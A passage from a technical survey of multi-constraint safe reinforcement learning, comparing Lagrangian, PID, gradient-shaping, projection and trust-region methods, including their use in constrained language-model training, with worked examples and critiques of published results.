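| 18 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

After one step the car has the best feasible policy, but both multipliers are zero, so nothing stops it from accelerating further. By the time the energy multiplier reaches 0.67, the energy cost is far above its limit, and the multiplier keeps growing until the cost falls below that limit. The multiplier peaks at more than twice the value needed, so the car slows to less than its original speed. Both multipliers then fall and the cycle starts again. The constraints also interfere with each other because the lane multiplier rewards firmer steering, which uses energy. This is partly why the energy cost stays over its limit after the lane cost has come back down.

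A different kind of oscillation occurs when the best policy is random. Consider the earlier choice between the shortcut (return 10, cost 10) and the long way round (return 5, no cost), under a cost limit of 4. With a multiplier of 0.5, each route scores 7, which is also the return of the best feasible policy (taking the shortcut 40% of the time). In a CMDP over all random policies, the right multiplier always gives the best feasible return in this way (the duality gap is zero). But every mixture of the two routes also scores 7, so the learner has no reason to choose 40%. The shortcut always scores higher if the multiplier is any smaller, and the long way round always does if it is any larger.

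### Damping the swings

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel recognised the pattern from control engineering in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020). The multiplier is a running total of past excesses, so the standard update is what engineers call integral control, and badly tuned integral controllers overshoot and oscillate in this way.

Their analysis treats training as motion. For one constraint that must hold with equality, let $c(\theta)$ be the excess. If updates are very small and frequent, the parameters obey

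$$\ddot\theta+A\,\dot\theta+K\,c(\theta)\,\nabla c(\theta)=0,$$

which resembles the equation for a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the policy back towards the limit, and $A$ acts as friction. It is made up of the curvature of the return and of the cost. In the car example both are straight lines, so $A$ is zero and the swings continue indefinitely. Adding a term to the multiplier in proportion to the current excess, with strength $\beta$, changes $A$ to $A+\beta\,\nabla c\,\nabla c^{\top}$. The extra friction acts in the direction in which the cost changes.

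Stooke and colleagues also add a term that responds to increases in cost, which gives the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule:

$$\nu=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,D\big).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current excess, $I$ is the running total of excesses (never below zero), and $D$ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The derivative term can raise the penalty before the cost reaches its limit. Setting $K_P=K_D=0$ gives the ordinary method. In the car example, adding a proportional term with $K_P=1$ lowers the peak energy excess from 0.58 to 0.36. From the eighth step on, both costs stay within 0.08 of their limits.

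Stooke and colleagues tested the rule in Safety Gym with PPO, a common learning algorithm that limits how much each update can gain by changing an action's probability. The ordinary multiplier update overshot or oscillated in most environments. A larger $K_I$ removed the swings, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the return fell. Adding a proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept a four-legged robot's return high over a wide range of $K_I$. A derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. The new rule reached combinations of high final return and low total violations during training that the ordinary one never did.

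All of these experiments used a single cost function that covered every hazard. The PID rule can run separately for each of several constraints, and Stooke and colleagues note that their analysis extends to that case. But the rule corrects only the timing of each multiplier, not the way the constraint gradients combine.

### What gets lost in the sum

The policy update depends on the costs only through the single vector $\sum_i\nu_i b_i$, where $b_i$ is the gradient of cost $i$. Very different situations can produce the same vector.

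Opposed gradients can cancel in a weighted sum. Suppose a car drives too fast on some stretches and too slowly on others, so it violates both a maximum and a minimum speed limit. If its policy has only one setting for speed, the two gradients are $+1$ and $-1$. With equal multipliers they sum to zero, the same as if both constraints were satisfied. Both multipliers keep rising, but the sum stays at zero as long as they remain equal.

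When two constraints penalise the same behaviour, their gradients add up. A car that takes bends too fast also leaves its lane, so the speed and lane constraints both push it towards slower driving. This is harmless in the long run because two multipliers of 0.5 have the same effect as one of 1. During training, however, both multipliers respond to the same mistake and their total climbs twice as fast, which worsens overshoot and makes the car too cautious.

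The units of each cost also matter. If an engineer records lane deviation in centimetres instead of metres, the excess and its gradient are both 100 times as large. After one update from zero, the constraint's multiplier is also 100 times as large, so the constraint's contribution to the policy update is 10,000 times as large. A cost in small units can therefore outweigh collisions, which are rare and have small averages. To balance the reward against one cost, Stooke and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. In their tests, learning was then almost identical whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

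### Leaving out gradients that repeat or oppose others

Gradient Shaping (GradS) addresses conflicting and redundant gradients by leaving some constraints out of each update. In *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2024) compare gradients by the cosine of the angle between them. Two constraints are redundant at the current policy if the cosine is above a chosen positive threshold, and conflicting if it is below a chosen negative one. A pair that is redundant for one policy can be independent for another.

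At every update, GradS puts the constraints in random order and keeps the first. It goes through the others in turn and keeps each one that neither repeats nor opposes any constraint already kept. It then picks one of the kept constraints at random and uses only that constraint's gradient, scaled by its multiplier and by the fraction of constraints kept.

Yao and colleagues concede that averaging all the constraint gradients should eventually lead to the best policy. But they argue that it hinders learning along the way, because redundant constraints make the agent too cautious and conflicting ones can trap it near its starting point. The random choice is meant to help it escape.

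Their main experiments used the Circle task with three simulated robots (a ball, a car and a drone) and four learning algorithms with learned multipliers. The two-constraint version limits boundary crossings and high speed, and these constraints are probably redundant. The three-constraint version adds a minimum speed, which probably conflicts with the maximum. The comparison methods were the plain sum, a rule that penalises only the worst violation, and a modified version of the CRPO algorithm that picks one constraint at random. The table averages the individual results for the twelve combinations of robot and algorithm, each covering five seeds. "Cost" is the worst cost as a multiple of its limit, so a value above 1 is a violation.

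| Method | Two constraints: reward | Cost | Within limit | Three constraints: reward | Cost | Within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 203 | 1.30 | 7 of 12 | 166 | 2.12 | 0 of 12 |
| Worst violation only | 217 | 1.00 | 5 of 12 | 139 | 2.08 | 1 of 12 |
| One at random | 309 | 2.06 | 2 of 12 | 514 | 2.48 | 1 of 12 |
| GradS | 278 | 1.04 | 5 of 12 | 347 | 0.83 | 8 of 12 |

With two constraints, the plain sum was cautious but usually safe. Its average cost was high only because one unstable combination reached 5.6 times its limit; without that combination, the average would be 0.92. With three constraints, the plain sum failed everywhere and earned less than half the reward of GradS. This is good evidence that it works badly when constraints conflict. Of the methods in the table, only GradS kept its average cost within the limit with three constraints, though four of its twelve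 combinations exceeded the limit by up to 18%.

Oddly, GradS and the random rule earned more reward with the third constraint than without it. The random rule far exceeded its limits, but GradS mostly kept to them. If the other limits stayed the same, an extra constraint cannot raise the best feasible reward, so the GradS agents with two constraints must have stopped well short of it. A minimum speed forces the agent to move, which is how it earns reward in Circle.

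It is less clear why GradS succeeds. When it drops no constraints, it is identical to the random rule. When it drops one of two redundant constraints, its formula pushes against the costs only half as hard as the random rule would with the same multipliers, yet its average cost was half the random rule's. Yao and colleagues blame the random rule's violations on one type of constraint outnumbering another, but that cannot happen with two constraints of different types. The way they adapted CRPO to use multipliers may explain part of the gap.

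The printed algorithm also never checks whether a constraint is violated. A constraint that is comfortably met, with a multiplier of zero, can come first in the random order and make GradS remove a violated one that conflicts with it. The convergence theorem guarantees little, because its bound on the constraint gradient grows with every constraint that GradS removes. If GradS removes an average of at least one per update, the bound is no tighter than the limit on gradient length that the theorem already assumes.

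Yao and colleagues also increased the number of constraints in the ball task, and GradS performed consistently while the plain sum struggled. They made the extra constraints by slightly changing the existing speed and boundary limits. GradS removes exactly these kinds of near-copies, so the experiment provides little evidence about many constraints that are truly different.

### Turning down the reward near danger

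A single multiplier per constraint applies in every state, so the car's risk gets the same weight on an empty road as next to a pedestrian. In *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024) instead limit the expected future cost from every state and action the policy can reach, which requires a multiplier that varies from state to state.

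Objective Suppression approximates it with a formula. Let $Q_R(s,a)$ be the expected future reward after action $a$ in state $s$, and $Q_{C_i}(s,a)$ the expected future cost of type $i$. The policy gradient weights each action by

$$e^{-\kappa\sum_iQ_{C_i}(s,a)}\,Q_R(s,a)\;-\;\sum_i w_i\,Q_{C_i}(s,a)^2 .$$

With $\kappa=3$, the reward keeps 74% of its weight at a total expected cost of 0.1, 22% at 0.5 and 5% at 1, while the penalty grows with the square of the cost. The effective multiplier is the weight on the cost divided by the weight on the reward. For one constraint with $w=1$, it rises from 0.13 to 2.2 to 20 at those three cost levels.

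This multiplier reacts immediately, so it avoids the slow build-up that caused the car's swings. But it doesn't keep rising until a constraint is met, so nothing drives the cost down to a specified limit. The designer still has to choose $\kappa$ and the weights $w_i$ by hand.

Zhou and colleagues added the formula to Recovery RL, which switches to a second policy, trained to reduce risk, whenever an action looks too dangerous. In one test, a simulated ant had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or collapsing. In the other, Safe Bench, a simulated car had to make progress along a route without colliding or leaving its lane. The ant results, shown in the first columns, are averages over five seeds, and the driving results are averages over three.

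| Method | Ant: reward | Collisions | Collapses | Car: reward | Collisions | Out of lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 1,134 | 69.7 | 0.39 | 159 | 0.55 | 63.0 |
| Recovery RL | 1,280 | 6.5 | 0.42 | 125 | 0.24 | 33.4 |
| With suppression | 1,215 | 4.4 | 0.43 | 83 | 0.08 | 13.0 |

For the ant, suppression with $\kappa=3$ cut collisions by a third and reward by 5%. Recovery RL alone was very sensitive to the weight on collapsing. Too high a weight made the recovery policy ignore obstacles, and too low a weight made the ant collapse in front of them. Suppression eased this conflict but did not remove it. With $\kappa=1$, collisions fell further, to 2.9, but collapses rose to 0.54. The further drop in collisions is unexpected, because the formula suppresses the reward less at $\kappa=1$ than at $\kappa=3$.

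In the driving test, collisions fell by two thirds, but reward also fell by one third, which Zhou and colleagues describe as "a small decrease". Some of the improvement may come from the car driving less, which gives it fewer chances to crash. That doesn't explain all of it, because per unit of reward, collisions still fell by about half and lane violations by about 40%. The exact ratios are uncertain because the test used three seeds and reward varied widely.

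Zhou and colleagues, several of whom work at the self-driving company Nuro, also trained a variant on thousands of miles of recorded driving. It improved on Recovery RL alone by 2% in collisions and 38% in harsh braking. They then deployed it on a fleet and report, without giving figures, that its performance matched the simulation. They never compare Objective Suppression with a learner that has adjustable multipliers, so their results don't show whether it does better than the Lagrangian method.

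### Language models usually have one cost

The weighted sum is the usual way to constrain language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to produce answers that score well. A penalty on the KL divergence from the original model keeps the trained model close to it. The policy is the language model, and each word fragment it writes is an action.

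*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) is an early study with more than one constraint. It trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations, a task that has little to do with danger. One score measured similarity to a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the right intent, such as asking or informing. Training on either score alone improved results on a separate evaluation at first and then made them worse. The evaluation averaged automatic measures of text quality because human ratings were too expensive.

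The proxy point is the score at which further increases start to do harm, and it can serve as a limit. One method keeps the model as close as possible to the original while holding each score at its proxy point, with a learned multiplier for each. Another maximises the scores under three constraints: a cap on each of the two scores and a limit on the KL divergence. The limits are difficult to set one at a time because the two scores are correlated. The best joint target differed from the pair of proxy points found by training on each score separately.

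Later work has often returned to a single constraint. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used the method as a baseline with only one reward model. Safe RLHF, a widely used framework by Dai and colleagues, maximises a helpfulness score while limiting a single harmfulness score. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) both formulate their problem this way. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reduces the problem to a search for one number, the multiplier. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls Safe RLHF's problem the standard one and tests its algorithm on it with a model of just 70 million parameters.

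A single harmfulness score hides the same kinds of conflict as a weighted sum, but at the earlier stage when people rate the outputs. If they rate privacy leaks, insults and dangerous instructions on one scale, a model can offset an increase in one with a decrease in another, and no multiplier will change in response.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, allow any number of constraints in their theory and address oscillation during training. Many guarantees for multiplier methods apply to the average of all the policies that training produces, but a company deploys the last one. For a simple linear problem, they show that if the policy and the multiplier both update from each other's old values, every update multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2\sigma^2}$, where $\alpha$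 is the step size and $\sigma$ measures how strongly the two interact. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\sigma=1$, the distance grows by only 0.5% per update, but after 500 updates it is twelve times as large. Their remedy predicts the next policy and multipliers, then uses those predictions to make the update.

### Three constraints on a language model

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained language models under three constraints at once. They started from GRPO, a popular method that needs no separate network to estimate how good a situation is. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers and standardises their rewards by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. An answer's standardised reward is called its advantage. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the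 others less likely.

The constrained version gives each constraint a cost of 1 if an answer violates it and 0 otherwise, so a limit of 0.01 means at most 1% of answers may violate it. Every constraint $k$ has an adjustable number $z_k$, and so does the reward, $z_R$. These determine the weights:

$$\nu_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_R}+\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad \nu_R=1-\sum_k\nu_k.$$

After each batch, the learner compares each constraint's share of violations with the limit and raises the weight of any constraint that exceeds it. Since the weights add up to 1, a constraint can dominate the update without making it enormous.

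The order in which the costs and the reward are standardised and combined matters a great deal. Adding them up with their weights and then standardising the total gives each standardised part an effective weight of $\nu_k\sigma_k/\sigma_S$, where $\sigma_k$ is the spread of that part within the group and $\sigma_S$ is the spread of the total. A part that varies widely therefore gets more influence than its multiplier alone would give it, and changing one multiplier changes $\sigma_S$ and hence the influence of all the others. Girgis and colleagues instead standardise each part before combining them.

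Suppose a model should write short solutions to mathematics problems without giving wrong answers. The reward is minus the number of tokens (word fragments), with a weight of 0.1, and a wrong answer has a cost with a weight of 0.9. Four sampled answers then have these advantages:

| Tokens | Answer | Advantage if combined first | Advantage if standardised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | wrong | 1.35 | −0.77 |
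| 200 | wrong | 0.42 | −0.86 |
| 300 | right | −0.42 | 0.86 |
| 400 | right | −1.35 | 0.77 |

Combining before standardising makes the model more likely to give short wrong answers, even though correctness has nine times the weight of length. Standardising first favours the correct answers, but it doesn't help when all four answers are wrong, because their standardised costs are then all zero and the constraint has no effect on that prompt.

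The main language experiment used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The reward favoured short solutions. The three constraints required a correct format in 99% of cases, a whole-number answer in 99%, and a correct result in 75%, 90% or 95%, depending on the model's size. None is a safety limit. GDPO, one of the comparison methods, also standardises each part first but has no learned multipliers. PPO-Lagrangian has learned multipliers and a second network that estimates values. The table gives the share of correct answers on the test problems, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

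| Method | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4% (347) | 64.2% (753) | 89.1% (328) |
| GDPO | 62.9% (297) | 77.0% (330) | 76.8% (127) |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 64.0% (247) | 75.1% (335) | 73.1% (120) |
| Constrained GRPO, standardised first | 71.2% (293) | 80.2% (350) | 88.7% (257) |
| Required | 75% | 90% | 95% |

Standardising first gave more correct answers than combining first at every model size, by 16 percentage points for the largest model. The largest model also wrote more than twice as many tokens when standardising came first, which would fit with the constraint stopping it from shortening its answers in ways that made them less accurate. Constrained GRPO was more accurate than PPO-Lagrangian at the smaller sizes and about as accurate at the largest, though it needed fewer tokens there and no second network.

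Every model missed its correctness requirement on the test problems, the middle one by almost ten points. Girgis and colleagues report that all the limits held on the training problems and call the difference a small shift. Multipliers respond only to violations during training, so they cannot correct for worse performance on later problems. A designer who needs 90% correctness in use would have to require more than 90% in training.

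The same study also tested real safety constraints. A 3-billion-parameter model that reads images and text planned routes for a simulated car, which had to avoid causing collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of scenes. In difficult scenes based on real recordings, the model that standardised first avoided causing collisions in 95.7% of scenes, stayed on the drivable area in 92.8% and drove in the right direction in 98.9%. Combining first was about as good on collisions and direction but reached only 88.7% on the drivable area, even though that constraint had nearly all the weight. Compared with standardising first, PPO-Lagrangian avoided more collisions (98.6%) and met the direction limit, but it stayed on the drivable area less often (89.1%) and made less progress along the route.

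The weights on the three constraints shifted during training. After about 2,500 steps, the car had learned to stay on the drivable area but was colliding more often, and most of the weight moved to the collision constraint. This is how the method should work when all the limits can be met together. If one can't, its weight keeps growing while the other weights shrink, and Girgis and colleagues warn that progress on the remaining constraints can then stop completely.

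## What happens when constraints overlap, conflict or are already violated?

CPO's linearised problem keeps the constraints separate, so opposed gradients cannot cancel in a sum as they can in the Lagrangian method, but they can still make the problem hard or impossible to solve. Rescaling the parameters so that the Fisher matrix becomes the identity turns the trust region from an ellipsoid into a ball of radius $R=\sqrt{2\delta}$ around the current policy. Each linearised constraint $b_i^{\top}x\le u_i$ defines a half-space, the set of steps $x$ on one side of a hyperplane. The update must lie inside the ball and in every half-space.

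The distance from the current policy to wall $i$ is $u_i/\ell_i$, where $\ell_i=\sqrt{b_i^{\top}H^{-1}b_i}$ is the length of the cost gradient in the rescaled coordinates. If the distance is more than $R$, the wall lies outside the ball and the constraint has no effect on this update. A negative distance means the policy is already on the wrong side. If the distance is below $-R$, no step within the ball can reach the permitted side.

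### Nearly parallel gradients

Suppose two costs are over their limits and we want the shortest step that lowers them by $r_1$ and $r_2$. Let both gradients have length 1 in the rescaled coordinates, and let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between them. The step is $x=-(\nu_1b_1+\nu_2b_2)$, and the multipliers solve

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&\rho\\ \rho&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\nu_1\\ \nu_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}r_1\\ r_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

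| Cosine $\rho$ | Reductions wanted | Multipliers | Step length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1.41 |
| 0.99 | 1 and 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 and 0.99 | 1.50 and −0.50 | 1.01 |
| −0.99 | 1 and 1 | 100 and 100 | 14.1 |
| −0.98 | 1 and 1 | 50 and 50 | 10.0 |

At $\rho=0.99$ the matrix has eigenvalues 1.99 and 0.01, so its condition number, the ratio of the two, is 199. A problem with a large condition number is ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data can produce large errors in the answer. Here, a 1% error in the two reductions triples one multiplier and makes the other negative. Multipliers must be nonnegative, so a solver drops the second constraint and gives all the weight to the first. If the error had gone the other way, the solver would have dropped the first constraint instead.

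This does limited harm when the gradients point the same way, because either constraint can substitute for the other. The multipliers change from half on each constraint to all on one and none on the other, but the step changes by only about 0.07. The harm is far greater when the gradients are opposed. At $\rho=-0.99$, lowering both costs by 1 takes a step 14 times as long as lowering one of them. If the learner estimates the cosine as −0.98, an error of about three degrees, its multipliers are half as large as they should be. Estimates from a batch of trips can easily be that far off.

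### Different scales and limits out of reach

Costs on very different scales also produce a large condition number, even if their gradients are perpendicular. With gradients of length 1 and 100, the matrix has 1 and 10,000 on its diagonal. This can cause errors because solvers stop at a tolerance, and many add a small number to the diagonal for numerical stability. Adding 0.01 hardly changes an entry of 10,000 but doubles an entry of 0.01, so the constraint with the weak gradient gets the wrong multiplier. An exact solution without the added number would be unaffected, because changing a cost's units multiplies its gradient and slack by the same factor and leaves the constraint boundary in place.

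After a violation, there may be no permitted step. In the earlier example with cost gradients $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, one update can lower either cost alone by up to 1.41, but it can lower both by at most 1 each. If both costs are 1.2 over their limits, one update can correct either violation but not both, and CPO's recovery formula doesn't cover this case.

### Raise the return first, repair afterwards

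Yang's group avoids the empty intersection by splitting the update in two. In *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020), or PCPO, the learner first takes the best step for the return within the trust region and ignores the costs:

$$x_r=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^{\top}H^{-1}g}}\;H^{-1}g.$$

If this step breaks the linearised constraint, PCPO then moves to the nearest point that satisfies it:

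$$x=x_r-\max\Big(0,\;\frac{b^{\top}x_r-u}{b^{\top}L^{-1}b}\Big)L^{-1}b.$$

The matrix $L$ defines "nearest". With $L=H$, the distance approximates the KL divergence to second order, and with $L=I$, it is the ordinary distance between parameters.

In the example with $g=(1,0)$, one constraint with gradient $(1,1)$, and a slack of 0.2, PCPO first takes the return step $(1,0)$, which exceeds the slack by 0.8, and then projects it to $(0.6,-0.4)$. This gains 0.6, while CPO finds $(0.8,-0.6)$ and gains 0.8. PCPO gains less because it chooses the point nearest to the first step that satisfies the constraint, which leaves part of the trust region unused.

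PCPO has an advantage over CPO once the constraint is violated. If the cost is 2 over its limit, CPO's recovery step lowers the return by 0.71 and still leaves a violation of 0.59. PCPO goes to $(-0.5,-1.5)$, which removes the whole violation in the linear model and lowers the return by only 0.5. But this step has length 1.58, so it leaves the trust region and the linear model becomes less reliable. Yang and colleagues prove that, for a feasible policy, the bound on overshoot is the same as CPO's. For an infeasible one, $\delta$ in the bound becomes $\delta+v^2/(2b^{\top}H^{-1}b)$, where $v$ is the current violation, so the guarantee weakens as the violation grows.

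In the PCPO experiments, only PCPO learned feasible policies in every task. The tasks were Circle and Gather, which were also used in the CPO experiments, and two traffic problems. In the first traffic problem, the agent had to control the lights on a grid of roads without keeping any light red for more than seven seconds. In the second, it had to drive a group of autonomous vehicles through a bottleneck without slowing human drivers for more than ten seconds. Averaged over the tasks, PCPO had 3.5 times less constraint violation than earlier methods and about 15% more reward. Part of its advantage over CPO may come from the small trust region. All methods used a size of $10^{-4}$, a hundredth of that in the original CPO experiments. A small trust region slows CPO's recovery from constraint violations, while PCPO's projection can move the policy outside the region.

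Measuring the projection distance with $L=I$ kept the cost lower than with $L=H$, but the return improved more steadily with $L=H$. Yang and colleagues attribute the higher costs under $L=H$ to an ill-conditioned or badly estimated Fisher matrix, which can turn the correction in a poor direction.

### Projecting onto one constraint at a time

Those tasks each had a single constraint. For several constraints, Yang and colleagues suggest projecting onto each in turn. This can go wrong, as the car with two parameters, steering firmness and speed, shows. Its lane cost has gradient $(-2,1)$ and its energy cost has gradient $(1,1)$. Suppose both slacks are 0.2, the return rises with speed alone, and the trust region has radius 1. The best permitted step is then $(0,0.2)$, which increases speed slightly and leaves the steering unchanged.

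The order in which the step is projected onto the constraints determines which limit the car exceeds. The return step is $(0,1)$. Projecting it onto the lane constraint gives $(0.32,0.84)$, and projecting that onto the energy constraint gives $(-0.16,0.36)$. The second projection loosens the steering to save energy, which puts the lane cost 0.48 above its limit. In the opposite order, the result is $(0.08,0.36)$, which exceeds the energy limit by 0.24.

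A second pass in the first order cuts the lane excess from 0.48 to 0.048. Each pass after the first multiplies the remaining excess by the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 0.1 here. If the cosine were −0.99, the factor would be 0.98, and reducing the excess to 1% of its starting value would take about 230 passes.

If the two constraints' gradients point in broadly similar directions, a single pass of projections satisfies both constraints, but the final step can still depend on the order of the projections. Lim and Yoo also show that, as long as no slack is negative, every projection that moves the step makes it shorter. With many correlated constraints, repeated projection can therefore make the update very small.

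Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced a more recent projection method, First-Order Projection-based Multi-Constraint Optimization (FPMCO), in *Multi-constraint reinforcement learning in complex robot environments*. According to the publisher's summary, Frontiers Journals' *Multi-Constraint Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Environments* (2026), FPMCO splits the problem into smaller ones and uses a projection based on KL divergence to satisfy each set of constraints. As a first-order method, it works with gradients and avoids heavy calculations with the Fisher matrix, which should also avoid the errors of inverting that matrix. Conflicts between constraints may still cause problems. If FPMCO projects onto the sets one after another, the order could matter, as it does for PCPO. According to the summary, FPMCO earned higher rewards than other algorithms on a new robot benchmark while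 keeping to several limits, but a publisher's announcement is weak evidence for that.

### Lowering several violations together

A learner that starts in violation of several limits could repair them one by one. Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, call this the naive approach and propose a step that takes all the constraints into account. Their algorithm, the safe distributional actor-critic (SDAC), solves the ordinary trust-region problem whenever it has a solution. If it has none, SDAC uses what they call gradient integration, which finds the shortest step that makes a required reduction in every cost:

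$$\min_x\;\tfrac12x^{\top}Hx\quad\text{subject to}\quad b_i^{\top}x+c_i\le0,\qquad c_i=\min\big(R\,\ell_i,\;v_i+\zeta\big).$$

Here $v_i$ is the current cost minus its limit, and $\zeta$ is a small safety margin. When a constraint is violated, $c_i$ is positive and the cost must fall. When a constraint has slack to spare, $c_i$ is negative and the cost may rise, but not past the margin. If the resulting step is longer than $R$, SDAC shortens it to $R$ without changing its direction.

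The cap $R\,\ell_i$ keeps a large violation from dominating the update. Suppose two costs have perpendicular gradients of length 1, the trust region has radius 1, and the violations are 30 and 0.5. Without the cap, the shortest step that corrects both violations is $(-30,-0.5)$. Scaling it to length 1 gives $(-1,-0.02)$, which barely reduces the second cost. The cap lowers the reduction required in the first cost from 30 to 1, the most that one update could achieve. The step is then $(-1,-0.5)$, or $(-0.89,-0.45)$ after scaling.

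Kim and colleagues compare their method, gradient integration, with the naive approach on a problem in two variables. The point $(x_1,x_2)$ must satisfy $x_1\ge0$ and $x_1\le2x_2$, but it starts at $(-2.5,-3)$, which violates both. With steps of length at most 1 and no safety margin, gradient integration reaches the permitted region in four updates. The naive approach, which repairs the first violated constraint with full-length steps, takes nine, because each repair of the second constraint lowers $x_1$, eventually violating the first again.

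Gradient integration provably satisfies all constraints after a finite number of updates, provided that the trust region is small enough and some policy meets every limit with room to spare. The proof also assumes that every cost is a convex function of the parameters, which is not generally true of a neural network policy. It needs this assumption to ensure that the small problem always has a solution. The earlier car, which has one setting for speed and violates both a maximum and a minimum speed limit, has no step that lowers both costs. If the costs were convex, this could happen only when no setting satisfied both limits, but without convexity a distant setting might satisfy both and the gradients would not reveal it.

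The theory also doesn't show that gradient integration is faster than the naive approach. Kim and colleagues derive a worst-case time for each and argue that combining gradients should shorten it, but they concede that this argument depends on an assumption that doesn't hold.

The experiments compared SDAC with other algorithms on three simulated walking robots that had to follow speed and direction commands. Cassie has two legs, while Laikago and Mini-Cheetah have four. The three constraints covered body tilt, body height and foot timing. Over five seeds, SDAC earned the highest return on all three robots and needed 1.93 times fewer steps than the next-best algorithm to satisfy every constraint. SDAC also estimates costs in a new way, so this speedup may not come from its recovery rule alone. When only the recovery rule was changed, gradient integration still reached feasibility sooner and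 more steadily than repairing the constraints in order.

The computation needed for gradient integration grows with the square of the number of constraints. With three constraints, SDAC was the third fastest of four algorithms to train.

### Removing constraints that cannot matter

LOCU, Lim and Yoo's method, tries to simplify the problem before solving it. It first computes the natural gradients of the return and of every cost, then all the inner products between them. These give each gradient's length, its angle to the others, and the distance to each constraint boundary.

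LOCU drops a constraint if its boundary lies outside the trust region. In the Circle experiments, $\delta$ was 0.001, so $R$ was about 0.045. In the linear model, a cost whose gradient has length 2 can then change by at most 0.09 in one update, so LOCU can safely ignore its constraint if the slack is larger than that. The true cost is curved, so even when the linear model satisfies a constraint, the cost can exceed its limit by an amount proportional to $\delta$ and to the curvature.

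LOCU also drops constraints whose gradients are close to zero, because dividing by a gradient's tiny length is unstable. This can remove a constraint that the policy currently violates. The linear model gives no direction for reducing that constraint's cost, so the algorithm does not act on the constraint until its gradient grows again.

Next, LOCU groups constraints whose gradients point in nearly the same or nearly opposite directions. It measures the angles with the Fisher matrix, whereas the Gradient Shaping method of Yao and colleagues uses ordinary angles. The two measures can differ widely. If $H$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 100, the gradients $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are perpendicular by the ordinary measure, but their Fisher cosine is 0.98. The second parameter affects the policy so strongly that it can change very little within the trust region, so the two constraints are nearly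 duplicates within one update.

LOCU represents each group by the constraint closest to its boundary (or the one with the worst violation). Only these representatives and the return determine the directions in which the policy may move, but every constraint that passed the screening still applies. LOCU therefore discards directions of movement, unlike Gradient Shaping, which discards constraints.

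Lim and Yoo prove a bound on how differently two grouped constraints can respond to a step. The bound is loose, since at a cosine of 0.95 (an angle of 18 degrees) it allows the responses to differ by up to 32% of the largest possible response, though they call the effect negligible. Their tests support that claim better. Grouping at cosines of 0.95, 0.9 or 0.8 led to very similar final returns, and every cost stayed within its limit.

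### A round trust region in a few dimensions

LOCU now has a short list of natural gradients, one for the return and one for each representative. It turns them into perpendicular directions of length 1 with a method that the chemist Per-Olov Löwdin published in 1950 for overlapping atomic wave functions. If the columns of $S$ are the natural gradients, then

$$O=S^{\top}HS,\qquad E=S\,O^{-1/2},$$

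and the columns of $E$ are the new directions. The more familiar Gram–Schmidt method keeps the first vector's direction and changes each later one to fit those before it. For two vectors 53 degrees apart, it would turn the second by 37 degrees. Löwdin's method turns both outwards by about 18 degrees, so neither has priority and the order doesn't matter.

Every allowed step is now $x=Ew$, where $w$ has one entry per direction. The update becomes

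$$\max_w\;(E^{\top}g)^{\top}w\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|w\|\le R,\qquad (E^{\top}b_i)^{\top}w\le u_i .$$

This is CPO's problem in a few dimensions, with a round trust region. LOCU starts with the full step that most improves the return and accepts it if it breaks no constraint. Otherwise, it adds the most violated constraint to a list and finds the best step that lies exactly on the boundaries of all the listed constraints. It then removes any constraint whose multiplier is negative, adds any that the new step violates, and repeats until there are none to remove or add.

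This procedure also handles the earlier case in which the constraints $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ both bind and CPO's update formula fails. LOCU checks for this case and returns the point where the two constraint boundaries meet, $(0.2,0)$.

Changing to orthogonal directions makes the trust region round but does not separate the constraint boundaries, although Lim and Yoo present these directions as the remedy for constraints that interact. By their own formulas, the inner products between the representatives' gradients in the new coordinates are the same as those between the natural gradients in the old ones. If two nearly parallel representatives both bind, the equations for their multipliers therefore still contain the ill-conditioned matrix. LOCU probably avoids this mostly by adding constraints one at a time, because a step that satisfies one near-duplicate usually satisfies the other. General-purpose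 solvers may benefit more from the new coordinates, since the trust region no longer depends on the lengths and angles of the gradients.

### Recovering from several violations at once

When any remaining constraint is violated, LOCU stops optimising the return. It computes the shortest weighted average of the violated costs' gradients, using non-negative weights that sum to 1, and moves in the opposite direction. In the linear model, this direction lowers every violated cost.

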